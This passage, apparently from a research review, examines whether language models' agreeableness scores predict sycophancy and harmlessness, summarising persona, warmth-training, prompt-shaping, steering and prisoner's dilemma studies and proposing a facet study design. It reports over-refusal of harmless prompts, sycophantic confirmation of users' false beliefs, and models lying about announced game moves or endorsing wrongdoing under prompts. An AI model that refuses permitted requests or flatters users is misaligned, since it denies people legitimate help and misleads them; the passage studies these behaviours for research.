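| Jain and colleagues | Contrasting prompts | Direction in internal activity | Weaker than for extraversion |

The two persona studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Han and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with the default assistant and found little change in sycophancy. When *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* makes a similar comparison, agreeable characters are usually less sycophantic than the default. Its positive correlations come from comparing agreeable characters with disagreeable ones, which Han and colleagues did not test. Disagreeable characters who contradict everyone, such as a ruthless financier, can produce a correlation even if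 agreeable characters are no more sycophantic than the default assistant.

The amount of variation matters too. Llama 3.1 8B's ratings of the 275 characters had a standard deviation of .20 on the scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The 30 characters in the study by Kocielnik and colleagues produced a standard deviation of 0.16 points, about a fifth as much. A standard formula estimates how a correlation shrinks when scores vary less:

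r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the original correlation and u is the new standard deviation divided by the old one. With u = 0.2, a correlation of .87 falls to .33 and one of .57 falls to .14. The value of .14 lies inside the interval that Kocielnik and colleagues found for agreeableness without characters. The formula holds only if the underlying relationship is the same in both studies, which is doubtful because they used different models and tests. But narrow variation alone could make a fairly strong correlation appear absent.

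Agreeableness may also affect answers differently across the behavioural tests. A user who states an opinion and asks for agreement invites the character to be pleasant before it has taken a position. In the dilemma test, the model has already chosen an answer, and siding with the user may mean endorsing something it considers wrong. If it is strongly concerned for the people in the dilemma, agreeableness could make it less willing to switch. Separate scores for compassion and flexibility would help here, because the two could push the answer in opposite directions and leave the overall correlation near zero.

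None of the positive results shows that assistants with higher agreeableness scores are more sycophantic. The correlations in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* show that several small models can play characters consistently, since the same character description shapes both the rating and the reply. The study has no agreeableness scores for the default assistants. The two studies that compared default models covered 12 and 11 models, and their estimates were either unstable or too imprecise to show whether the relationship is positive or negative.

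### Training models to be warm

A more direct way to look for a cause is to change a model's manner by training and measure what else changes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They trained five language models on example replies written to be warmer and more empathetic, then compared each with its original version on factual questions, some of which included a mistaken belief from the user.

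The warm versions made more errors and were more likely to confirm the user's mistake, particularly when the user also expressed sadness. Models trained to be colder did not show the same loss of accuracy, so further training alone cannot explain the result. Unlike the correlations between characters, this is evidence of cause and effect. The users' beliefs were also false, so agreeing with them was clearly an error.

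Warmth in this experiment is a quality of the replies, not an agreeableness score. It is closest to the compassion facet, so the result fits poorly with the earlier prediction that compassion goes with harmlessness and flexibility with sycophancy. A model that learns to comfort people may also learn to avoid correcting them, because corrections make its replies less comforting. Alternatively, the warm examples may have taught the models to accept what users say as well as to use a kinder tone. Giving the original and warm versions a HEXACO inventory would show which facets changed. If altruism rose and flexibility did not, sycophancy would have increased without any rise in the facet meant to measure giving way.

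Rehani and colleagues found a link between how empathetic and how sycophantic a chatbot seems. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because the Social Sycophancy Scale records readers' impressions, and a reader who likes or dislikes a reply may rate several of its qualities accordingly. A gentle reply may also seem sycophantic even when it corrects the user. The scale's separate groups of items could help check this. If compassion scores are related to excitement but not to uncritical agreement, the compassionate models may only sound flattering. If they are also related to uncritical agreement, and the same models confirm more false beliefs on factual questions, the problem goes beyond tone.

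## Testing agreeableness scores against measured harmlessness

The warmth experiment measured accuracy and sycophancy, not harm. Connecting agreeableness with harmlessness requires tests in which a bad answer could hurt someone.

Comparing agreeableness scores with measured harmlessness can support three claims: that changing a model's agreeableness changes how harmless it is, that models with higher default scores are more harmless, and that particular facets, such as compassion, are responsible for either link. Nearly all published experiments change agreeableness within a model, so they are weak evidence for ranking assistants by their default scores and even weaker evidence for the role of particular facets.

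### Harmful answers and needless refusals

The most direct measure of harmlessness is how often a model complies with harmful requests, as counted by a judge that is usually another language model. Some researchers instead use a classifier to rate how toxic a model's text is, or study prosocial choices, such as whether the model cooperates in a game when it could gain by not doing so. Multiple-choice ethics tests are easy to run, but choosing the approved answer is different from handling a harmful request well.

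A model may give few harmful answers because it also refuses harmless requests, a problem called over-refusal. Ordinary ability tests do not detect this, since a model that refuses anything remotely sensitive still answers questions about arithmetic or history. OR-Bench-Hard-1K tests for over-refusal with 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, on subjects such as medicine, computer security and crime fiction. Replies that decline but offer something else count as refusals.

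Over-refusal can also produce a misleading correlation between agreeableness and harmlessness. Let A be the agreeableness scores of a group of models, H their rates of harmful answers and O their over-refusal rates. The correlation between A and H with over-refusal held constant is

r(AH·O) = (r_AH − r_AO × r_HO) / √[(1 − r_AO²)(1 − r_HO²)]

Suppose agreeableness correlates −.40 with harmful answers, so more agreeable models look safer. Suppose also that over-refusal correlates .50 with agreeableness and −.80 with harmful answers. The partial correlation between agreeableness and harmful answers, controlling for over-refusal, then has a numerator of −.40 − (.50 × −.80) = 0. In this invented sample, the agreeable models' general reluctance to answer accounts for the whole correlation.

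### Setting agreeableness by prompt

In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) put a personality description in the system prompt and then ran several benchmarks. The high-agreeableness description has 11 adjectives, including trustful, moral, honest, cooperative, humble and sympathetic, each preceded by "extremely". The low one uses their opposites, and the medium one describes the model as neither high nor low. On the 300-item IPIP-NEO, the prompts moved agreeableness scores close to 5 (high), 1 (low) and 3 (medium).

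The table gives percentages. Commonsense ethics is the share of correct judgments about whether conduct is wrong. TruthfulQA is the share of correct answers to questions that people often get wrong because of a false belief. "Answers changed" is how often a model changed its answer after a challenge. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Agreeableness prompt | Commonsense ethics | TruthfulQA | Answers changed | MMLU |
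|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 71.4 | 83.2 | 9.5 | 84.6 |
| | High | 72.4 | 83.8 | 16.0 | 84.7 |
| | Medium | 64.7 | 86.2 | 1.2 | 84.6 |
| | Low | 41.3 | 80.5 | 1.6 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | None | 67.0 | 71.5 | 79.2 | 77.8 |
| | High | 68.6 | 71.0 | 92.8 | 75.8 |
| | Medium | 70.4 | 77.2 | 37.6 | 75.8 |
| | Low | 38.4 | 57.2 | 6.4 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 63.0 | 49.6 | 91.7 | 63.5 |
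| | High | 59.6 | 50.3 | 91.5 | 61.9 |
| | Medium | 60.7 | 58.3 | 73.5 | 62.1 |
| | Low | 43.0 | 47.7 | 58.1 | 52.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | None | 64.9 | 77.2 | 62.5 | 89.0 |
| | High | 68.5 | 78.0 | 51.1 | 88.0 |
| | Medium | 61.5 | 86.4 | 31.6 | 88.1 |
| | Low | 44.7 | 74.5 | 23.9 | 87.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 71.5 | 78.1 | 40.5 | 89.4 |
| | High | 73.1 | 80.4 | 40.0 | 88.8 |
| | Medium | 67.8 | 83.9 | 26.1 | 88.6 |
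| | Low | 39.5 | 75.0 | 13.2 | 87.6 |

Prompting for low agreeableness lowered commonsense ethics scores by 20 to 32 points in every model, while prompting for high agreeableness changed them by less than 4 points in either direction. Four of the models already scored above 4 on agreeableness, so the high-agreeableness prompt had little room to raise their scores. This does not explain the small change in DeepSeek-V3, whose agreeableness rose from 3.17 to 4.72 while its ethics score rose by only 1.6 points.

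The drop under the low prompt looks more like acting than a loss of moral understanding. The commonsense questions have two options, so a model that could no longer tell right from wrong would score about 50%. All five models scored between 38% and 45%, which suggests they often recognised the right answer and gave the other one. GPT-4.1's scores on three other parts of the ethics test (duty, justice and virtue) fell by 1.5 points or less. The low prompt also describes the model as "extremely immoral" and "extremely dishonest", so a model that approves of wrongdoing is following an instruction. The result doesn't show how a model would answer if it were merely cold or quarrelsome.

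### Why the medium level looks best

Fitz and colleagues recommend default system prompts with high conscientiousness, high openness, and medium agreeableness and extraversion, because these levels improve or preserve safety without reducing ability. The medium agreeableness prompt raised TruthfulQA scores in all five models, by 3 to 9 points, and made all five less likely to abandon an answer. MMLU scores fell by at most 2 points.

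In the paper's full results, however, a medium prompt for any of the Big Five traits, not just agreeableness, raised TruthfulQA scores and reduced answer-changing in every model. In GPT-4.1, the medium agreeableness prompt also moved the other four domain scores to exactly 3.00. Telling a model that it is neither high nor low in a trait apparently makes it more neutral in general, which may be why its accuracy improved.

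The drop in commonsense ethics scores is more closely tied to agreeableness than the gain in accuracy is. The scores fell in four of the five models under the medium agreeableness prompt. In GPT-4.1, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, they were lower than under any of the other four medium prompts. This makes sense, since only the medium agreeableness prompt describes the model as neither moral nor immoral. A developer who wanted the gain in accuracy could probably get it from a medium extraversion prompt with a smaller drop in ethics scores.

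None of these benchmarks counts harmful answers or over-refusals. The closest is WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't measure whether a model would share that knowledge. A lower WMDP score is arguably safer, although Fitz and colleagues count drops in it as losses in safety. The recommendation is therefore based on truthfulness and resistance to pressure, and its effect on harmlessness is unknown.

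### Training on personality statements

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, counted harmful answers. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to reply "I do not agree with this statement" to 66 IPIP statements that describe undesirable tendencies, such as "I insult people". None of the statements mentions a harmful request.

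The training method, latent adversarial training, alternates between two steps. An algorithm first searches for a small change to the model's internal activity that makes the model agree with the statement, then adjusts the model until it disagrees despite that change. The aim is to make the response hard to disrupt, as well as to teach the model the right words.

After 30 training steps, Qwen3-8B gave almost no harmful answers to plain harmful requests or to requests altered to get past its safeguards. Its scores on general knowledge, arithmetic and TruthfulQA hardly changed. For comparison, the researchers applied the same kind of training to 4,947 harmful prompts paired with refusals, adding 165,297 harmless prompts to preserve the model's abilities. Training on the personality statements worked at least as well on most of the tests.

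The effect was smaller in Mistral 7B, which started with much weaker safeguards. After only eight training steps, with no settings adjusted for that model, its harmful answers fell by an average of 82% across six tests. The model still complied with 33% of plain harmful requests, down from 79%.

Merzouk and colleagues recognised that a model trained to reject statements might simply have become more inclined to refuse. They therefore gave three versions of Qwen3-8B the 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench-Hard-1K:

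| Version of Qwen3-8B | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Original | 53% |
| Trained on personality statements | 66% |
| Trained on harmful prompts | 99% |

The model trained on harmful prompts had learned to refuse nearly every prompt that sounded dangerous. Without this test, its low rate of harmful answers would have looked like a success. The model trained on personality statements still distinguished many harmless prompts from harmful ones, so general refusal cannot fully explain its improvement.

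The 13-point increase in over-refusal is still substantial. The share of harmless prompts that the model answered fell from 47% to 34%, a drop of more than a quarter. Some of the fall in harmful answers probably comes from the same reluctance to answer, but the data do not show how much. The researchers tested over-refusal only on Qwen3-8B, so this reluctance could account for more of the reduction in the other models.

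### What agreeableness contributed

The statements cover agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability. The paper lists a related set of 66 statements from the same pool: 26 for agreeableness, 23 for conscientiousness and 17 for emotional stability. None of the experiments trains on agreeableness alone.

The researchers trained several altered versions. They trained one on statements about artistic interests, intellect and sociability, which have no obvious link to safety. For a second, they shuffled the replies. For a third, they inverted the replies, so the model learned to agree that it insults people and to deny that it loves to help others.

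All three alternatives could reach a low rate of harmful answers, but they lost much more ability than the original recipe did. At a rate of 5% harmful answers, the original recipe kept at least 19% more of its score on a short general-knowledge test than any alternative.

In the inverted version, which trained the model to describe itself as callous, harmful answers fell. They should have risen if a more agreeable self-description made the model harmless. One explanation is that heavy training damaged the model until it could no longer give useful instructions of any kind. The choice of statements clearly affected how much ability the model kept, but these experiments do not show that agreeableness reduced the harm, and its contribution could be large or close to zero.

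The training prompt included a sentence allowing the model to decline a question, which might have taught it to refuse. The researchers ruled out this simpler explanation by removing the sentence, and the rate of harmful answers to plain requests was still only 4%. Versions trained to agree with desirable statements also became less harmful, though they lost more ability, so practice in disagreeing cannot fully explain the drop in harmfulness.

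They report no personality scores after training, so it is unclear whether the model would have scored higher on an agreeableness inventory. They also report no sycophancy test, which would have been useful because the pool includes the statement "I contradict others", and a model that learns to reject it may become less willing to correct a user.

### Cooperation with people who do not cooperate

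Harmlessness also includes how a model treats others when it could profit at their expense. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* tests this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played 10-round games against five computer programs with fixed strategies, such as always defecting or copying the opponent's last move.

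The researchers set one Big Five trait at a time to 1 or 5 and left the other four at the model's own scores. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect. With agreeableness at 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated with any opponent. With agreeableness at 5, all three models cooperated readily. GPT-4o also cooperated more with programs that defected, and it earned less than under any other setting. GPT-5 was harder to exploit.

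The prompt's wording explains much of this. It describes the model as "strongly prioritizing self-interest" at level 1 and "highly cooperative and trusting" at level 5, and one of the game's two moves is called "Cooperate". The prompts for the other four traits contain no comparable hint, so their small effect is unsurprising. The experiment shows that these models can turn a description of a trait into matching behavior, but it does not show that agreeableness as a trait governs their cooperation.

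Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, confirms that the study appeared in *Scientific Reports* and quotes its conclusion that the models showed no clearly exploitative behaviour, even under personality manipulation. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the preprint's results. One of the five opponents always cooperated, and a model that defected against it in every round would have scored 50 points while the opponent scored none.

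Cooperation is also an imperfect measure of harmlessness because an agent can refuse to cooperate without harming anyone who deserves better. Against a program that always defects, an agent that always cooperates earns nothing and gives its opponent 50 points, whereas mutual defection gives each player 10. If a study counts every cooperative move as prosocial, the highest score will go to an agent that always cooperates, even when it is being exploited.

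### Steering agreeableness inside a model

Steering a model's internal activity avoids putting the words "cooperative and trusting" in its prompt during the game. In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) compared the activity of Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, on contrasting prompts for each Big Five trait. They then added the resulting agreeableness direction to the model's activity while it played.

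Against an opponent that always defected, the unsteered model's median cooperation rate was 0%. Steering it toward agreeableness raised the rate to 44%. Against an opponent that moved at random, steering reduced retaliation after a defection from 100% to 25%. In another version of the game, players announced their moves beforehand. The unsteered model made a different move from the one it had announced in 70% of rounds, while the steered model did so in 0% or 10%, depending on the opponent.

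The drop in lying is the best sign in these games that agreeableness can make a model treat others better. But the model also became much easier to exploit, and conscientiousness reduced lying almost as much (to 10% or 20%). The contrasting prompts may also have added ideas of honesty and cooperation to the direction.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, steered a narrower part of a model's activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. To find an agreeableness feature, they compared 500 pairs of sentences about the same situation. In one pair, someone comforts a friend after a break-up or sticks to practical realities. They then added the chosen feature to the model's activity:

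h′ = h + αφw

Here h is the original activity, w is the feature's direction, φ is the feature's highest recorded activation and α is the steering strength, set to +5 or −5. The model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason. On TRAIT, the test of everyday situations, its agreeableness rose from 71% to 78% with positive steering and fell to 63% with negative.

The researchers also ran a test of social skills. These are some of the scores they report, in per cent:

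| Task | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger management | 29 | 52 | 52 |
| Ethical competence | 44 | 46 | 46 |
| Social warmth | 49 | 50 | 51 |
| Creative skill | 67 | 63 | 47 |
| Detail management | 54 | 50 | 37 |
| Decision-making | 49 | 47 | 42 |

Zhang and colleagues say this improves social conduct but slightly weakens the ability to work independently. The table supports the decline better than the improvement. Steering agreeableness up did not change the scores for anger management or ethical competence. Steering it down lowered ethical competence by about 3 points. The exact percentages are consistent with a set of 71 questions, in which case the difference would be two answers. Only the drop in anger management is large, and it too is based on a few dozen questions.

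The pattern resembles that of the prompt experiment, where lowering agreeableness did damage and raising it helped little. Developers have already tuned these models to give considerate answers, which may leave little room for improvement. None of the steering experiments includes harmful requests, so they cannot show whether a more agreeable model would refuse such requests.

### Whether default scores predict harmlessness

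Even if changing a model's agreeableness reliably changed its harmlessness, default agreeableness scores might not predict which assistant is safer, because a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests without affecting how it describes itself. Testing whether the scores predict safety requires default scores and behavioural data from many models. No study described here was designed for that, but two published enough data for a rough check.

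In the study by Fitz and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest default agreeableness, at 3.17, while the other four models scored between 4.03 and 4.15. Yet DeepSeek-V3 had the highest commonsense ethics score, just ahead of GPT-4.1. Across the five models, agreeableness and commonsense ethics correlate at about −.5. This does not support the hoped-for positive link, but it is not evidence that agreeableness makes models less ethical either. The correlation depends almost entirely on DeepSeek-V3, and more capable models may do better on ethics questions because they understand them better.

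The prisoner's dilemma results are more informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had almost identical default agreeableness scores, between 4.24 and 4.27, but played differently when the prompt didn't mention personality. GPT-3.5 Turbo cooperated most with opponents that defected. GPT-5, whose instructions were to get as many points as possible, often cooperated until the last round and then defected. Against an opponent that copies GPT-5's previous move, this strategy earns 32 points instead of 30.

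When the researchers then gave each model a description based on its own questionnaire scores, cooperation generally rose. GPT-5's cooperation with cooperative and reciprocating opponents approached 100%. If the questionnaire had captured how GPT-5 already behaved, the description should have made little difference.

Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues (2026) did not measure personality scores, but their paper, *The Company You Keep*, offers a hint about warmth. They wrote 192 messages in which users describe manipulative, selfish or callous behaviour and ask for approval. They then collected replies from four default models and used GPT-4o to classify them. About 90% of the replies corrected the user, 4% endorsed the behaviour and fewer than 1% were refusals, so counting refusals would have revealed almost none of the differences between the models.

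Claude Sonnet 4.5 never endorsed the behaviour, and its corrections scored lowest for caring language. Llama 3.3 70B's caring score was more than eight times as high, and it endorsed the behaviour in about 2% to 6% of cases, depending on the setting. The contrast between these two models fits the worry that warm models are too indulgent, but Qwen3-Next 80B endorsed the behaviour most often overall, including in 23% of the mildest cases. Four models are also too few to separate the effect of warmth from other differences between developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had also drafted the messages, which may have helped it recognise what was wrong with them.

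### Whether particular facets matter

None of these studies reports a facet score alongside a rate of harmful answers. The prediction that compassion, sympathy and HEXACO altruism correlate with harmlessness therefore remains a hypothesis.

The manipulations also mix the facets. Fitz and colleagues use adjectives in their prompts that cover all six agreeableness facets of the IPIP-NEO. The high-agreeableness description in the prisoner's dilemma study combines trust, harmony and concern for others' well-being in one sentence. Any of these could have produced the effect.

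The feature that Zhang and colleagues steered may be narrower. They built their sentences from all six NEO facets, but the words that activated the feature most included "gently", "empathy" and "compassion", so it may be closer to compassion than to giving way. If so, the fact that strengthening it did not improve ethical competence is weak evidence against the compassion hypothesis. The feature could also reflect gentle wording more than concern for anyone, and the researchers did not test it facet by facet.

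The games suggest that trust and concern for others could have opposite effects on harmlessness. The agreeable version of Mistral Nemo kept its word more often, but it also kept cooperating with an opponent that always defected. An assistant faces a similar situation when a user gives a false reason for a dangerous request. A trusting model might believe the reason, while a compassionate one might still refuse the request. Raising both facets could therefore leave the rate of harmful answers unchanged, even if each had a strong effect on its own.

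## Designing a study that can tell the facets apart

The missing study would give one set of models a facet inventory, a sycophancy test and a harmlessness test. It would test the predictions that flexibility predicts sycophancy better than altruism does and that altruism is the better predictor of harmlessness. If the inventory were the IPIP-NEO, its cooperation scale would stand in for flexibility and its sympathy scale for altruism.

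*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gives another reason to start with flexibility. It proposes three kinds of sycophancy, each a combination of HEXACO facets that includes high flexibility. The warm kind adds gentleness, the flattering kind adds low sincerity, and the conflict-avoiding kind adds anxiety. These hypotheses are untested, but a researcher who records them before collecting data cannot later pick whichever facet happened to correlate.

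### Models, checkpoints or personas

Comparing finished models shows whether a facet score helps someone choose between assistants, but not whether the facet causes the behaviour, because a developer who trains for one quality often trains for others too. Models from one developer also share data and methods, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models. Leaving out each developer's models in turn, as Contreras did, is an easy way to check whether the result depends on a single developer.

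Ten checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) from a single run are weak evidence that a facet score and a behaviour are linked, because any two scores that drift upwards during the run will correlate. A researcher could get stronger evidence by training three copies of each of a dozen base models: one to yield more in disputes, one to show more concern for third parties, and one on neutral examples. Comparing each of the first two copies with the neutral copy of the same base model removes the differences between base models and can show cause and effect. With 12 base models, this design has an 80% chance of detecting an average change of about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the change across base models.

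A researcher can easily create hundreds of personas, but they support conclusions only about characters, not about the default assistant. Kocielnik and colleagues found that personas made self-reports more stable between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but did not generally make behaviour match those self-reports.

### Why repeated answers are not extra models

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) separates the unit of observation, which is one reply to one item, from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing a researcher samples or manipulates independently. In a comparison of models, the experimental unit is the model. Treating the replies as separate participants is an error called pseudoreplication. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that even replies from fresh conversations share a network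 and a training history, so they are not independent in the way different people's answers are.

Survey statisticians measure the size of this problem with the design effect:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

The design effect is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of answers per model and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same model. If 12 models give 30 answers each and ρ is .8, the design effect is 1 + 29 × .8 = 24.2, so the 360 answers carry as much information as 360 / 24.2, or about 15, independent ones. Collecting 300 answers per model instead of 30 would still give the equivalent of about 15 independent answers.

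A model can give much the same answer each time it is asked a question. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 25 models for advice on everyday dilemmas, 20 times each at temperature 1. On dilemmas that divided human raters evenly, a model's own answers still agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. Single answers from ten models of different families agreed more than 83% of the time. Adding models therefore helps more than collecting more answers from the same model, but it may add less variety than a researcher expects.

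The simplest sound analysis averages each model's answers into one score and uses the number of models as the sample size. Some researchers keep every answer and use standard errors that allow for clustering by model, but such standard errors work badly with few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. According to the paper, with 11 to 20 models, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%.

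### How many models

With N models, a correlation reaches p = .05 when it exceeds

r = t / √(t² + N − 2)

where t is the critical value of the t distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom. For 12 models t is 2.23, so r must exceed 2.23 / √(4.97 + 10), or about .58. If the true correlation is .2, a study of 12 models can find a significant result only when chance nearly triples it. Any significant correlation from such a study is therefore likely to be an overestimate.

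The number of models that gives an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation r is approximately

N = (2.80 / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. For r = .2, z is .203 and N is about 194.

This calculation assumes perfectly reliable scores. The earlier formula for correcting a correlation for random error, rearranged, shows how much that error shrinks it:

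measured r = true r × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

If a facet score has a reliability of .5 and a behavioural score has a reliability of .8, a true correlation of .3 appears as .3 × √(.5 × .8), or about .19. The number of models needed to detect it rises from 85 to 216.

| True correlation | Models needed with perfect scores | Measured correlation with reliabilities of .5 and .8 | Models needed |
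|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | 194 | .13 | 488 |
| .30 | 85 | .19 | 216 |
| .40 | 47 | .25 | 120 |
| .50 | 29 | .32 | 76 |

Behavioural scores can be less reliable than self-reports. Contreras had 151 people rate the replies of 25 models to everyday requests. Each model's score rested on a median of 37 ratings, but the scores' reliability was only .31 to .62. At .31, even a perfect self-report could not correlate above about .55 with the ratings. Raising the reliability from .31 to .8 would take about nine times as much data of the same kind. Contreras suggests a larger set of prompts would help.

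Low reliability does not explain every missing correlation between self-reports and ratings. Guardedness, or caution about ambiguous requests, had the most reliable ratings in that study, but the correlation between those ratings and models' self-reports was −.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average. The result for deference (−.10) is less informative because the reliability of its ratings was only .31.

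### Measuring the facets and the behaviours

Every method adds its own errors, so a study needs at least two methods for each facet. One could be the HEXACO-100 and the other a set of scenarios, with forced-choice items as a third option. Flexibility measured by questionnaire should correlate more strongly with flexibility measured by scenarios than with altruism measured either way. If it does not, averaging scores from the two methods makes little sense. This is a risk, since Contreras found no relation between models' rankings on agreement items and their rankings on scenario items.

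Sycophancy and harmlessness need separate prompts and conversations. A sycophancy test should separately count the correct answers that the model drops after an objection and the false claims that it accepts from the prompt. It should also include correct objections, because otherwise the model that changes its answers least will get the best score. A harmlessness test should count both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests.

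Readers' impressions can supplement these counts. Rehani and colleagues found that perceived agreeableness correlated .48 with uncritical agreement and .29 with obsequiousness. Perceived empathy correlated .34 with uncritical agreement but was unrelated to obsequiousness, a difference that an overall sycophancy rating would not show.

The behaviour must also be repeatable. Kocielnik and colleagues tested sycophancy both in the same conversation as a questionnaire and in a separate one, and checked whether the same settings made a model more sycophantic in both. The correlation was −.02, compared with .98 for a test of implicit bias. No questionnaire can predict a behaviour that changes this much with the conversation. Running the sycophancy test twice under the same conditions would show how much of the behaviour is stable.

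People should do at least some of the scoring. Models' self-reports on Contreras's responsiveness scale, which covers engaging with and adapting to the user, correlated .53 with AI judges' ratings but only .18 with human ratings of the same models. The correlation with AI judges' ratings persisted after controlling for length and formatting. A study that checked self-reports only against AI judges could therefore find good validity that human ratings would not support.

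### Three possible results

The figures in the next table are invented. Each facet score is the average of two methods, and a high harmlessness score means few harmful answers. The numbers in brackets are partial correlations, which hold the other facet constant and are calculated with the same formula as in the earlier over-refusal example. A real study would also have to hold over-refusal constant.

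| Invented correlations | Facets separate | One general niceness factor | No relation to behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facet, different methods | .50 | .47 | .50 |
| Different facets, single methods | .24 | .47 | .24 |
| Flexibility and altruism, methods averaged | .32 | .64 | .32 |
| Flexibility and sycophancy | .45 (.44) | .40 (.20) | .05 (.07) |
| Altruism and sycophancy | .10 (−.05) | .40 (.20) | −.04 (−.06) |
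| Flexibility and harmlessness | .10 (−.03) | .40 (.20) | .03 (.01) |
| Altruism and harmlessness | .40 (.39) | .40 (.20) | .06 (.05) |

In the first column, holding the other facet constant barely changes the two predicted correlations and brings the other two close to zero. A developer could then look for a model with high altruism and low flexibility and expect it to be both safer and less sycophantic.

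In the second column, both facets measure the same general niceness. Correcting their correlation of .64 for unreliability gives 1.00, compared with .48 in the first column. The partial correlations do not fall to zero because each facet score is a noisy measure of niceness, so holding one constant removes only part of it. A researcher who tested only flexibility would find a partial correlation of .20 with sycophancy and might wrongly report a facet effect. If both facets predict both behaviours about equally well, that points to a general factor.

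In the third column, the facets are as distinct as in the first, but they describe only how models answer questions about themselves.

To tell the first column from the second, a study has to test the difference between two correlations, not just show that one is significant and the other is not. With a standard test for correlations from the same sample, it would need about 80 models for an 80% chance of showing that .45 exceeds .10, and about 110 for .40 against .10. Contreras could separate .53 from .18 with 25 models, but only just (p = .04) and without correcting for other tests. Few researchers can find 110 reasonably unrelated assistants, so the experiment with specially trained copies is attractive, even though it answers a question about training rather than about choosing a model.

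### Situational judgment tests

A situational judgment test describes a situation and asks what to do, so the model does not have to describe itself. TRAIT, by Lee and colleagues, is a test of this type with 8,000 questions. When eight models could reply freely, they refused about half of the items in the BFI and the IPIP-NEO but only 3% of those in TRAIT. Reversing the answer options changed about 62% of answers on the two questionnaires and 34% on TRAIT. Paraphrasing the items changed roughly a quarter of the answers on all three, so using scenarios did not make the answers less sensitive to wording.

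Lee and colleagues also placed each personality description in five different situations. For agreeableness, the models chose the same kind of answer in all five situations for only 12% of the descriptions, and split three to two for 52%. Choosing by coin toss would give 6% and 63%. The situation evidently matters a great deal, so a facet scale with four scenarios would be far too short.

Taubenfeld and colleagues built their dilemmas from questionnaire statements, so the results can be compared directly with self-report. They turned 155 statements into advice that a chatbot might give, then had a model write scenarios with one action that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked each scenario, and 2,262 scenarios remained after this check. The tested models replied in their own words, and another model matched each reply to one of the two actions. Two of the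 four traits are useful here, with empathy as a rough measure of concern for others and low assertiveness as a rough measure of giving way.

All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint on impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half of the time. This contrast is limited evidence of a mismatch, because the share of impulsive answers depends on how tempting the test's writers made those answers. Stronger evidence is that self-reports often failed to predict how the models ranked on the same trait. The test also measures what a model advises a user to do, not how it treats that user. An assistant could advise a user to confront a colleague and still abandon a correct answer when the user objects.

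Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Measure what Matters*, report better results with police scenarios. Each scenario offers six responses, one for each HEXACO domain. The scores were stable across repeated runs and tracked two outside benchmarks, TruthfulQA and a test of emotional understanding, better than questionnaire-style prompting did. However, the models were playing police officers, and the scores measure whole domains rather than individual facets. A model that picks the honest response must also reject the agreeable one, so a low agreeableness score may mean only that the model put honesty first.

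### Temperament profiles based on behaviour

Jeong uses almost no self-description. To measure whether a model gives way, the tester asks for its opinion and then disagrees for five turns, first politely, then by appealing to authority and emotion, and finally by challenging the model's competence. The score is the share of opinions the model abandons. Scores for nine small tuned models ranged from 0% to 100%, a far wider spread than most agreeableness questionnaires produce.

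The profile also separates behaviours that one word might cover. Gemma 2 gave up every opinion but mostly resisted false premises, while Qwen3 never gave up an opinion but was the most easily misled by false premises. The correlation between following formatting instructions and giving up opinions was .002, and Jeong calls the two fully independent. But with nine models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.66 to .67, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction.

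Scripts score the responses by counting keywords and applying simple rules, with no human raters. The full set of tests takes about 193 runs per model, which is manageable, but it has no scale for altruism. A facet study could use the tests to measure giving way, provided the researcher uses different prompts for the sycophancy outcome. Otherwise the predictor and the outcome would be almost the same test, and a high correlation between them would mean little.

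### Trait scores read from activations

A researcher with access to a model's internal activity can try to read a trait from it. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, prompt a model to show a trait, to avoid it, and to answer neutrally, and average the activity in each condition. An AI judge scores the first two sets of replies from 0 to 100. The method then finds how far the neutral activity lies along the line from the avoiding condition to the showing condition:

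c = (n · v) / (v · v)

score = s₋ + c(s₊ − s₋)

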